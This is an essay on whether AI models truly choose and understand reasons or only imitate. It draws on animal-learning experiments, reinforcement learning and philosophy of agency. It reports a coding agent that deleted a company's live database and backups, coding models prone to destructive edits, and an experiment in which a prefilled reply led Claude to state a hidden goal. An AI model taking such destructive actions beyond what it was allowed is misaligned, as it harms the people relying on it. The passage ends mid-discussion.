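# Telling Genuine Choice and Understanding of Reasons from Imitation in AI Systems

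## What is being asked, and what counts as imitation

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can choose what it does and understand the reasons for it, or only reproduce the outward signs of doing so. Most of the current dispute concerns large language models ("models" for short), the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these networks on a huge amount of human writing, much of which shows people making decisions and defending them, and then reward the networks for acting well. When a model refuses a bad request and gives a sensible explanation, both the refusal and the explanation could therefore come from the human text or the reward.

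Imitation here means producing the outward form of choice or understanding because that form was in the training data or earned reward, without the capacity that the form normally indicates. With people, we can usually infer the capacity from the form. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen observes that we take someone who says "It's raining" to know about weather and to have felt rain. The article also describes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand resembling Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of him. A model's resemblance to a human reasoner, by contrast, comes from training rather than chance. It remains an open question what training had to build inside the network to produce that resemblance.

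### How developers build a language model

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). During pre-training, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

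A network trained to predict text can do well by copying when a passage recurs often in its training data, but copying works badly for most other text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs a method of multiplication. Similarly, a story might have Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue that story, the network needs some way to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer Anthropic, describe the multiplication case as "understanding", but whether that word applies is in dispute. The safer conclusion is that training on prediction can give a network a working method. Keller and Eisenmann respond to critics who infer simple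 processing from a simple training objective by pointing out that evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This analogy shows that complex processing is possible, but it cannot show which processing a particular model has.

After pre-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. They first fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or programs grade them, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Many recent models also learn in this way to write a reasoning trace, which is working text that precedes the answer. A finished model has therefore learned partly from what people wrote and partly from how its own outputs were graded. Reinforcement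 learning can also build skill without examples to copy. Marks and colleagues point to networks that began with random weights and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from any human games.

Developers shape a model's conduct in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's improved behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. An outsider who sees such a model behave well usually cannot tell which stage was responsible.

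The last step is to let the model act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. It describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", a program that gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to outside tools and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. The harness lets the model take actions, such as deleting files, as well as write text.

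### Three things called imitation

People who say that a model "just imitates" may mean that it retrieves stored text, reproduces a general pattern, or plays a character. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Language models do retrieve memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B will continue the opening line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word with very high probability, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) attributes this to memorisation of the passage, since nothing about English makes that continuation likely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered the whole of that book, and of *1984*, almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It tested only fourteen books, though, and in most runs the output followed the original for part of the first chapter and then diverged. As a control, *Extracting memorized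 pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) included four books published after the tested models finished training. The models produced boilerplate and familiar quotations, such as a Bible verse, but no text unique to those books.

Retrieval is also the easiest kind of imitation to check for if you have the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches the full training text of the OLMo models, trillions of tokens, and marks every passage in an answer that appears there verbatim. A match suggests where the wording came from, but the lack of one rules out only verbatim copying.

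A model can reproduce a general pattern in words that nobody has written before. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that models can work out in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, which is presumably a new question to them. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, 99 per cent of its routes were accurate, but the map implied by those routes had invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through the street grid. The model had learned many local regularities but had no coherent world model, meaning an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides behaviour. It was built for one narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about how well a general assistant represents anything, but it does show that a model can perform almost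 perfectly without a coherent world model.

Playing a character is a stranger case. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a conversational model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. Their evidence comes from the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a model to think of an object, asks questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, so it cannot have fixed on one at the start. They concede that a hidden note naming the object would remove the problem. On their view, there is no "true" voice behind the parts, and the model is role-playing "all the way down".

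Marks and colleagues develop the idea further, arguing that pre-training gives a model a large repertoire of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training would have encouraged this goal. The model's stated motive came from a familiar role, since making paperclips is the stock ambition of a rogue AI in cautionary tales.

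But a character's actions need not all be imitation in the sense defined above. Playing a competent adviser in a new situation requires working out what competent advice would be. Shanahan and colleagues grant that once role-play has real effects, for instance through email, the line between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) finds little difference between role-play and authenticity when an agent carries out a user's task, but denies that the agent has needs or desires of its own.

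It is also unclear whether the character accounts for everything. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a human speaker flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the human's words, and the Assistant did not speak. In one version, the model still gave 88 per cent probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other, whereas the same model before post-training typically gave the two sides nearly equal probability. Marks and colleagues do not think this settles whether anything besides the Assistant has preferences, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

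### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a small firm gives an AI assistant access to its storage, and someone at the firm asks it to free up space by deleting an old folder. The folder holds the only backup of the firm's records. The assistant refuses and writes, "This is your only copy. If I delete it, you will have no way to recover your data."

The AI system may have refused because that kind of text is common. Manuals and forums are full of warnings about backups, and a refusal usually follows such a request.

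An AI system might also avoid deleting something because training penalised deletion. This would be consequence-driven behaviour, which exists because similar behaviour had good results in the past, whether or not the system represents those results. Developers do train models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were prone to destructive actions when a user's edits conflicted with their own. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

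The assistant may instead foresee that the records will be lost and refuse because it values keeping them, which would make the refusal a goal-directed choice. Or it may understand that the loss matters because the firm needs its records, and that the backup is worth protecting for the firm's sake. An assistant that understood this would delete the same folder if the firm wanted the data erased to protect someone's privacy.

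All four explanations predict the same refusal and the same stated justification, since a model can learn both from the manuals. A model can also act against reasons it is able to state. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in nine seconds. (The hosting provider later said that it had restored the data.) When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and in the longer extract printed by Gizmodo it described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". But the agent also wrote that it had not checked how storage worked across the company's test and live systems, so it may have lacked a fact about the storage rather than a grasp of why data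 matters.

A tester learns more by changing the facts that made the refusal right. The table gives the simplest prediction for each kind of assistant, assuming the one with foresight has the plain goal of preserving data.

| Situation | Repeats common text | Avoids what training penalised | Foresees the loss | Grasps why the loss matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is the only backup | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
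| A tested second copy exists | Probably refuses, as the request reads much the same | Refuses | Deletes | Deletes |
| The request is to discard the key that decrypts the only backup | Complies, unless warnings about keys are common too | Complies, as nothing gets deleted | Refuses | Refuses |
| The firm wants its only copy erased because former customers asked for this | Depends on which kind of text is more common | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes, after checking that the firm knows no copy remains |

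The privacy request is the most informative because it separates foreseeing a result from knowing why it is bad. The top and bottom rows have the same loss of data and differ only in the reason.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same logic with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores past measurements, while EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt². On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if a time is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no answer and EQUATION can still give one. Anyone who judged by the test score would pick the wrong program as the one that captures how falling works.

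Real models are harder to separate than these two programs. Human text contains requests for erasure as well as warnings about backups, and a careful grader may have penalised deletion only when the user would have objected. A sceptic can explain a model's behaviour in any finite set of changed cases by proposing that it learned more patterns. This explanation becomes less plausible as the cases become more varied and less like the training data, but no single case refutes it.

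Failure is ambiguous as well. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could say that the person would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. The psychologist who devised the transparent version took such failures as a sign that models do not track beliefs at all. When later researchers spelled out that a person can see into a transparent bag, many of the errors went away. Likewise, an assistant that throws away the decryption key might care about the firm's records but not realise what the key is for.

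### Three families of tests

The table is a plan for a behavioural test, which looks only at what a system does across situations. A functional test checks whether a system's internal states play the causal roles that define choice or understanding. For example, researchers could suppress the network's representation of the folder as the only copy and see whether the refusal disappears. An introspective test checks whether a system's reports about itself depend on the states they describe. If they do, the assistant would explain its refusal differently if something else had caused it.

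None of these tests measures consciousness, so an assistant might pass every one of them and feel nothing. That would matter on theories that make experience a condition of choice or of understanding, but not on others. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers once tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, and that some now defend a version of it on the ground that imagining is a conscious act. For example, a person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand the fact better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Cheryl Chen sets a different condition, that whoever understands must be "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. A middle position holds that experience supplies the materials for understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an accurate idea of love without having felt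 it, but a person who has formed that idea understands love through the idea rather than the feeling.

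## Theories of when behaviour shaped by consequences becomes choice

In the backup example, one assistant refuses to delete the folder because training penalised deletion, and another refuses because it foresees the loss and wants to prevent it. Psychologists have long argued about the same difference in animals. In *Selection by consequences* (1984), B. F. Skinner argued that three processes shape human behaviour, each by keeping what had good results. Natural selection preserves the inherited behaviour of organisms that reproduce. Operant conditioning strengthens whatever an individual did just before something good happened, so a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. Cultures keep practices that benefit the group. Skinner thought this kind of causation occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", which fits AI systems that learn from reward.

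Skinner gave purpose no separate role in explaining behaviour. "Selection replaces purpose", he wrote, in a passage that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11* (2019). *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* quotes him as saying that operant behaviour "is the field of intention, purpose, and expectation". On this view, a rat does press a lever "in order to" get food, but the phrase describes its history of getting food and doesn't imply that it is thinking of food. If Skinner was right about all behaviour, asking whether an AI system really chooses would make little sense, because people's behaviour would also be entirely consequence-driven. Each of his opponents names something that a history of reward could leave out.

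### Stored values and planning

Computer scientists have turned something close to operant conditioning into an algorithm. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a learner that moves between situations, or "states", and keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. The number, Q(s,a), estimates how much reward will follow in total if the learner takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every action, the learner corrects one entry:

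Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the state the action led to. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets contain the difference between the learner's new estimate and its old one, and the learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update removes. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry.

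Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges on the correct values with probability 1 if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The learner can end up behaving perfectly without learning which action leads where, because the table records how good each action is but not why.

A planner, by contrast, stores a map of what each action leads to and how good each result is, and uses it to work out an action's value when it has to decide. The two kinds of learner may act exactly alike in a stable world, but they behave differently when a result changes in value.

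Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, which it always eats. Eating is worth 10, pressing brings no reward in itself, ignoring the lever is worth 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.1. After enough training, the entry for pressing is 10. The rat then eats the same food in another cage and falls ill, which makes eating it worth −10. If the rat has only the table, its entry for eating changes but its entry for pressing does not, because each update corrects only the action just taken. The rat therefore still presses when it returns to the lever. If the lever still delivers the food, the entry for pressing falls to 10 + 0.1(0 − 10 − 10) = 8, then to 6.2, and drops below 0 only after the seventh press. A planner combines two facts it already has, that pressing brings the food and that the food is now bad, and doesn't press.

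Some cases fall in between. Watkins and Dayan point out that a learner that remembers past episodes can run them through the update again, and that repeating this endlessly would amount to calculating the best actions from everything it has observed. In the example, replaying the memory "I pressed and food came" seven times overnight would lower the entry as much as seven real presses would. The rat would ignore the lever the next morning without ever having had a bad experience of pressing it.

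Developers of language models mostly use other reinforcement learning methods, which change the probabilities of outputs directly and need no table. These methods can also strengthen an action without the model learning why it worked.

### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran this test on rats. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received a second type free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to give one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been made ill, so a general effect of illness could not explain a difference between them. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats could not learn there that pressing led to food they now disliked. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food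 pressed less than the control group. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

If pressing depended only on a stored value, the two groups would not differ in this way. With no food coming, the value would fall at the same rate in both, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 with the numbers above. Skinner could correctly reply that the rats learned about both the lever and the food through consequences. But pressing itself had never had a bad consequence, so something in the rat had to connect the two pieces of learning.

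Rats trained for much longer kept pressing the lever for food that had become aversive, as they would if pressing had become a habit, and even rats with less training did not stop completely. The same animal can evidently act from a goal in one case and from habit in another. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether a system chooses in general, because the answer could differ from one of its actions to the next.

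In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used such results to propose a general standard, under which an animal's action should be explained by its reasons only if the action rests on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will cause it. *Actions and Habits* (Dickinson and Pérez, 2018) sets out how to test for each. Experimenters test for the desire by changing the value of the outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did. The belief criterion requires that this change affect the action because the action causes the outcome. A rat that pressed the lever less only because it had come to dislike the whole cage would fail this criterion.

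*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a case of failure in pigeons. A bird learns that a small visual signal precedes food, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever the bird pecks. The pecking dies away, the signal again comes before food, and the pecking returns. One pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. A bird that wanted the food and believed that pecking prevented it would have stayed away from the signal, but this one started pecking again because, when it stayed away, food followed the signal again.

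In ordinary conditions, the pecking would have looked sensible. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution makes much unreasoned behaviour look rational in the situations it fits, so we can tell whether an animal is acting on a belief and a desire only by observing it outside those situations. The same argument applies to AI systems, because training fits their behaviour to a particular range of situations. Adding a second copy of the firm's records is a devaluation test of this kind, because deletion is no longer harmful but the request stays much the same.

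A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, as with the assistant that discards the decryption key. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that work for sugar solution when hungry. Making them thirsty changes how they work for it, but only if they have previously tasted the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that tasting would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn of the same error in research on people, where goal-directed actions look like habits if the procedure doesn't lower the outcome's value enough.

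### From planning to acting for reasons

Passing a devaluation test is enough for goal-directed choice, since passing requires both representing an outcome and valuing it. Some philosophers think this already gives an artificial system reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even learners without such a model can have intent. It concedes that this conflicts with the everyday idea of intent, which suggests planning and some grasp of causes. Part of its motivation is practical, since intent helps define certain harms, such as deception.

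A learner that stores only a value of 10 for pressing a lever doesn't represent the food that the lever produces. The value would be the same if the lever produced water or warmth, so the learner has nothing to revise when it finds out that the food is bad. Training it to produce a result it doesn't represent is not enough for goal-directed choice, although a court might have good grounds to call well-trained habits intentional.

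The training method does not determine which kind of system results. Training on reward might give a network an internal planner, much as training on prediction can give it a method for multiplying numbers. Finding out whether a network has a planner requires examining it after training.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set a much stricter standard. They deny that current AI systems have even basic agency because these systems pursue objectives that someone else fixed in advance, yet they grant basic agency to a bacterium that steers towards food. The bacterium did not pick its objectives either, since natural selection fixed them. The remaining difference is that the bacterium keeps itself alive and the AI system doesn't. That difference is real, but it concerns whose interests an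 action serves, and a system could represent and value an outcome without having a body to maintain.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered these cases by where bad behaviour gets weeded out. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and those whose behaviour fails die. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what succeeds, which works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, which Dennett named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test an action on an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad idea without risking their lives on it. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, do this better by using tools that others made, above all words. The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is from stored values to planning, and Dennett thought a great many animals had taken it.

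A language model fits the sequence awkwardly because it receives the Gregorian's words from the start of its training, before it has acted on anything. It can use them to predict an action's likely results in its reasoning trace, which looks like Popperian testing. But the prediction counts as a test only if predicting a bad result would have changed the action.

### Choosing what to be moved by

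A planner can pursue a goal skilfully without ever asking whether the goal is worth having. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that such a planner lacks what makes someone a person. People have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. They also have second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug, so that he can understand his addicted patients, but does not want the craving to make him take it. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition to act on that craving.

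Frankfurt contrasted two addicts who both take the drug. One hates the craving and wants a different desire to be the one he acts on. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. A wanton may reason extremely well about how to get what it wants, so planning better doesn't bring an agent closer to being a person in Frankfurt's sense.

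Critics reply that circumstances can shape a second-order desire as much as any other. Formosa and colleagues describe people whose oppressive upbringing taught them to endorse the desires that keep them down. They think current AI systems are similar, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The objection is especially serious for AI, since a developer can train the endorsement together with the desire. But every human child also gets its first values from other people, so an imposed origin cannot disqualify AI systems without disqualifying humans too. The deciding factor has to be the ability to revise those values.

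Christine Korsgaard bases her account on a person's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. The person acts on a reason only if they conclude that it is. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, quotes her description of this ability as "our capacity to assess the potential grounds of our beliefs and actions". Frankfurt's unwilling addict qualifies as a person by siding against a craving, even with no argument for doing so, but Korsgaard requires a judgement about whether the craving gives any reason at all, a capacity she thinks other animals lack.

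*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) applies a similar, Kantian standard to AI. Rousse gives the contrasting example of a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener. The cat cannot examine whether the sound is good evidence of food, so it cannot revise its expectation as a person can. It would still stop coming if the sound stopped preceding food, and the rats in the devaluation experiments did more than that. Rousse's standard must therefore require more than adjusting to events. The system must withdraw an earlier claim because it has recognised that the claim is mistaken. Language models readily change their answers when a conversation changes, but Rousse argues that this flexibility alone does not meet the standard.

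It is hard to see from outside why a system changed its answer, so Fleig-Goldstein tries to avoid the problem by looking at how well it copes when its constraints change. A system is resource-rational if it uses the strategy that does best for its goal and environment within constraints such as limited memory or time. Meta-reflection is the capacity to stay resource-rational when those constraints change. A chess program that looks five moves ahead may have an excellent rule for choosing moves, but if it is allowed to look fifty moves ahead and keeps the same rule when a better one is available, it fails the test. A change only counts as a test if it makes the task harder or easier. A student who does equally well on an exam with 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted, but a change in the colour of the paper would not require adapting.

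Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment, which is more than a tendency to comply. Two vegans starving on an island might both eat meat, one because he gives in despite thinking it wrong, and the other because he believes the rule has an exception for survival. Their behaviour is identical, but a drug that increased their willpower might lead the first to refuse the meat and would change nothing for the second. An intervention like this can distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to a weaker rule.

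The evidence about language models is more ambiguous. In Fleig-Goldstein's example, GPT-3 agreed that 3 + 3 = 7 when a user insisted on it, and GPT-4 did not. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign of a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. But a developer could get the same result by penalising agreement with false corrections, which would give the model a stronger habit. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that conditioning can produce commitments, in dogs as well as in language models, and would not count this origin against GPT-4. A drawback of the account is that meta-reflection, despite its name, does not require a system to examine its goals. The tester sets the goal, and the system only has to keep achieving it. The account therefore measures how robustly a system pursues a goal, but reflective choice also requires the ability to assess and revise goals.

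These authors draw their lines in different places, and the backup assistant would need different abilities to get past each of them.

| Author | Where the line falls | What the backup assistant would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Skinner | Between behaviour that evolution selected and behaviour that an individual learned from results, with no further line for choice | Refuse because refusing has earned reward |
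| Heyes and Dickinson | At actions that depend on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it | Stop refusing once deletion no longer causes a loss |
| Dennett | At several steps, of which the one to Popperian creatures brings in foresight | Reject deletion on the first occasion, after predicting the loss |
| Frankfurt | Between creatures that care which of their desires moves them and those that don't | Want its concern for the records, and not its wish to please, to decide the matter |
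| Korsgaard | At the ability to ask whether an impulse is a reason | Ask whether preserving data is a good reason here, and drop it when former customers want erasure |
| Fleig-Goldstein | Nowhere sharply, since commitments vary in strength | Keep the records safe under misleading instructions and with less time or memory |

### Three meanings of "threshold"

A "threshold" between imitation and choice could mean a sudden increase in a system's capacities, a boundary between the two concepts, or the point at which there is enough evidence to attribute choice to the system. A person can accept one of these thresholds and reject the others.

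A jump in capacity would mean that a small change in a system's design or training made a large difference to what it could do. Neural networks do sometimes gain an ability suddenly during training, but a sudden change in behaviour can come from a gradual change inside the system. The replaying rat's value for pressing the lever falls gradually, from 10 to 8 to 6.2 and so on, reaching 0.63 after six replays and −0.43 after seven. If the rat always takes the action with the higher value, it presses the lever after six replays and ignores it after seven, which would look like a jump to someone who saw only its behaviour.

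Frankfurt's second-order volitions and the philosopher Christian List's conditions for free will each draw a conceptual line around what we are willing to call choice. Such a line can be sharp even where nature changes gradually, just as the law makes someone an adult on a particular birthday. Drawing the line is not a prediction that anything special happens inside a system at that point.

How much evidence is enough depends on how the answer will be used. Fleig-Goldstein notes that there is no exact age at which people become competent to drive, and no principled number of speeding tickets after which they should lose their licence, so societies set a number for practical purposes. A firm deciding whether to let an assistant delete files on its own could require less evidence than a court deciding whether to blame it, though neither decision would change what the assistant is.

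Dennett objected to the search for a first case, and illustrated the problem with an argument about mammals. If every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, then there must have been a first one, which contradicts the premise that its mother was a mammal. Nobody concludes that there are no mammals. Dennett advised giving up the demand for a dividing line, since a long series of creatures that were more or less mammals led from reptile-like ancestors to undoubted mammals. He thought that minds arose in the same way, out of parts that only sort of believe and sort of want. Fleig-Goldstein goes further and accepts that a toaster would have a weak commitment to toasting if it would fetch or order its own bread when it ran out.

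The objection works against the idea that there was a first moment of choice. It is weaker against the claim that choosing differs in kind from imitating, because differences in kind can develop gradually. Mammals are a different kind of animal from their distant ancestors, even though no single generation made the change. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, show how this could work for agency. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each may vary continuously, so every system has a position in a seven-dimensional space, and clusters in that space might correspond to different types of agent. The capacities also support one another. For example, a goal is of little use to a system that cannot tell which actions serve it. Together, the capacities let a system pursue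 a goal over time and as circumstances change. Chai and Railton therefore see a fundamental difference between a robot vacuum cleaner, which has these capacities to a low degree, and a speck of dust blown around the room by drafts.

The difference in kind is more than a choice of words only if the capacities work together in this way, or if the clusters stand apart with few systems between them. Animals are easy to sort partly because most of the intermediate creatures have died out, which leaves gaps between the clusters. Developers could fill similar gaps between AI systems by building as many intermediate ones as they like, such as one learner that replays its memories six times and another that replays them seven times.

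## The explanatory test: does describing a system as choosing explain what it does?

An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever to get food by spoiling the food and seeing whether the rat presses less. A language model has no single outcome to spoil, and nobody can list everything it might want. Dennett's more general method is to assume that a thing has beliefs and desires and see how well the assumption predicts its behaviour.

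Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats the thing as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If a friend wants coffee and believes that the only open café is across the street, we can predict that she will cross without knowing anything about her neurons. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

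In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) turns this method into a test for choice. His account of free will has three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient. Intentional agency is the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Alternative possibilities are different actions the agent could take. Causal control means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to its actions. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who breaks a vase. List argues that we should attribute free will to a system if our best explanation of its behaviour needs all three.

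List rejects Dennett's definition because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. For List, explanatory success indicates agency but does not constitute it, just as a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but does not constitute the ability to drive. On Dennett's definition, anything we can predict well enough by treating it as an agent is an agent, whereas on List's view a good imitation of an agent could mislead us, much as a forged licence could.

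### One number behind sixteen answers

A common reason for denying that models have beliefs is that they give inconsistent answers when a user rephrases a question. List replies that an accurate picture of the world would help a network predict text, so whether models have stable beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised an experiment to find out. They used 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has a secret role), and social science experiments with results for the model to predict. They put 16 questions to each model about every case. Some questions asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. If the model has a belief about the case, a single number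 z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model answers yes to question j, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that question. The formula is deliberately restricted so that, as z rises, the chance of a yes to each question can only move in one direction. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour, so the experiment would show nothing.

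Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Some questions also specified the stakes. Suppose that missing kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. If p is the probability of disease, testing is worthwhile when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Smolin and Wilder expressed this threshold in three equivalent ways: a probability of 33 per cent, a 2:1 weighting of the two errors, and a bet at 2:1 odds. A formula fitted to two of these framings predicted the capable models' answers to the third well.

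This is good evidence that capable models have something coherent behind their answers, at least for yes-or-no questions of fact. It is weaker evidence of choice, because one number would also predict the readings on sixteen displays wired to the same thermometer. The models did more than a thermometer does, since they combined an estimate with a set of stakes, but the instructions supplied the stakes. The experiment therefore supports the belief half of intentional agency but provides little evidence about whether models have desires of their own.

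### Alternatives in a deterministic program

When we explain an action by an agent's beliefs and desires, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals and picked one. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter could have picked another party. List concludes that anyone who explains an action this way has already accepted that the agent has alternatives.

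List argues that what a system can do depends on the level at which we describe it. This is his answer to the objection that a computer program's exact state may fix what it does next. Imagine two exact states of the backup assistant, m₁ and m₂, which differ in a few of the millions of numbers inside the network. The assistant has the same beliefs and desires in both. It believes that the folder is the only backup, and it wants to protect the records and please the user. The assistant will refuse to delete the folder if it is in m₁ and will delete it if it is in m₂. So both actions are possible given the assistant's beliefs and desires, although each exact state allows only one.

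Alternatives of this kind are common. A tossed coin may also be deterministic in its exact motion but open when described only as a "tossed coin", yet it doesn't choose to land heads. The requirements of intentional agency and causal control have to exclude it. They also limit when the alternatives can be open. If the assistant has already formed an intention to refuse, that intention should settle what it does, so the alternatives must be open before the intention forms.

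Alternatives don't have to be likely, either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he still chooses the drink. Martin Luther's supposed declaration, "Here I stand; I can do no other", is a harder case. Dennett had discussed it as a free choice made without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. An assistant that refuses to delete the folder in all of a thousand runs might also be choosing.

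The explanatory test won't satisfy philosophers who think free will requires indeterministic laws of nature. But their requirement doesn't separate AI systems from people, since human brains may be deterministic too.

### Why random sampling does not settle the matter

Language models usually pick each token by a random draw. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this randomness only appears to supply the missing freedom, because it makes an output unpredictable without making it the system's own.

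A simplified case shows why. Suppose the assistant's next token will be either "refuse", with probability 0.9, or "delete", with probability 0.1. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by changing the odds between two tokens from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)^(1/T). At T = 1, the odds of refusing stay at 9 to 1. At T = 2, they fall to 3 to 1, so the assistant deletes the folder in a quarter of runs instead of a tenth, although it has no new reason to do so. As T approaches zero, the probability that it refuses approaches 1.

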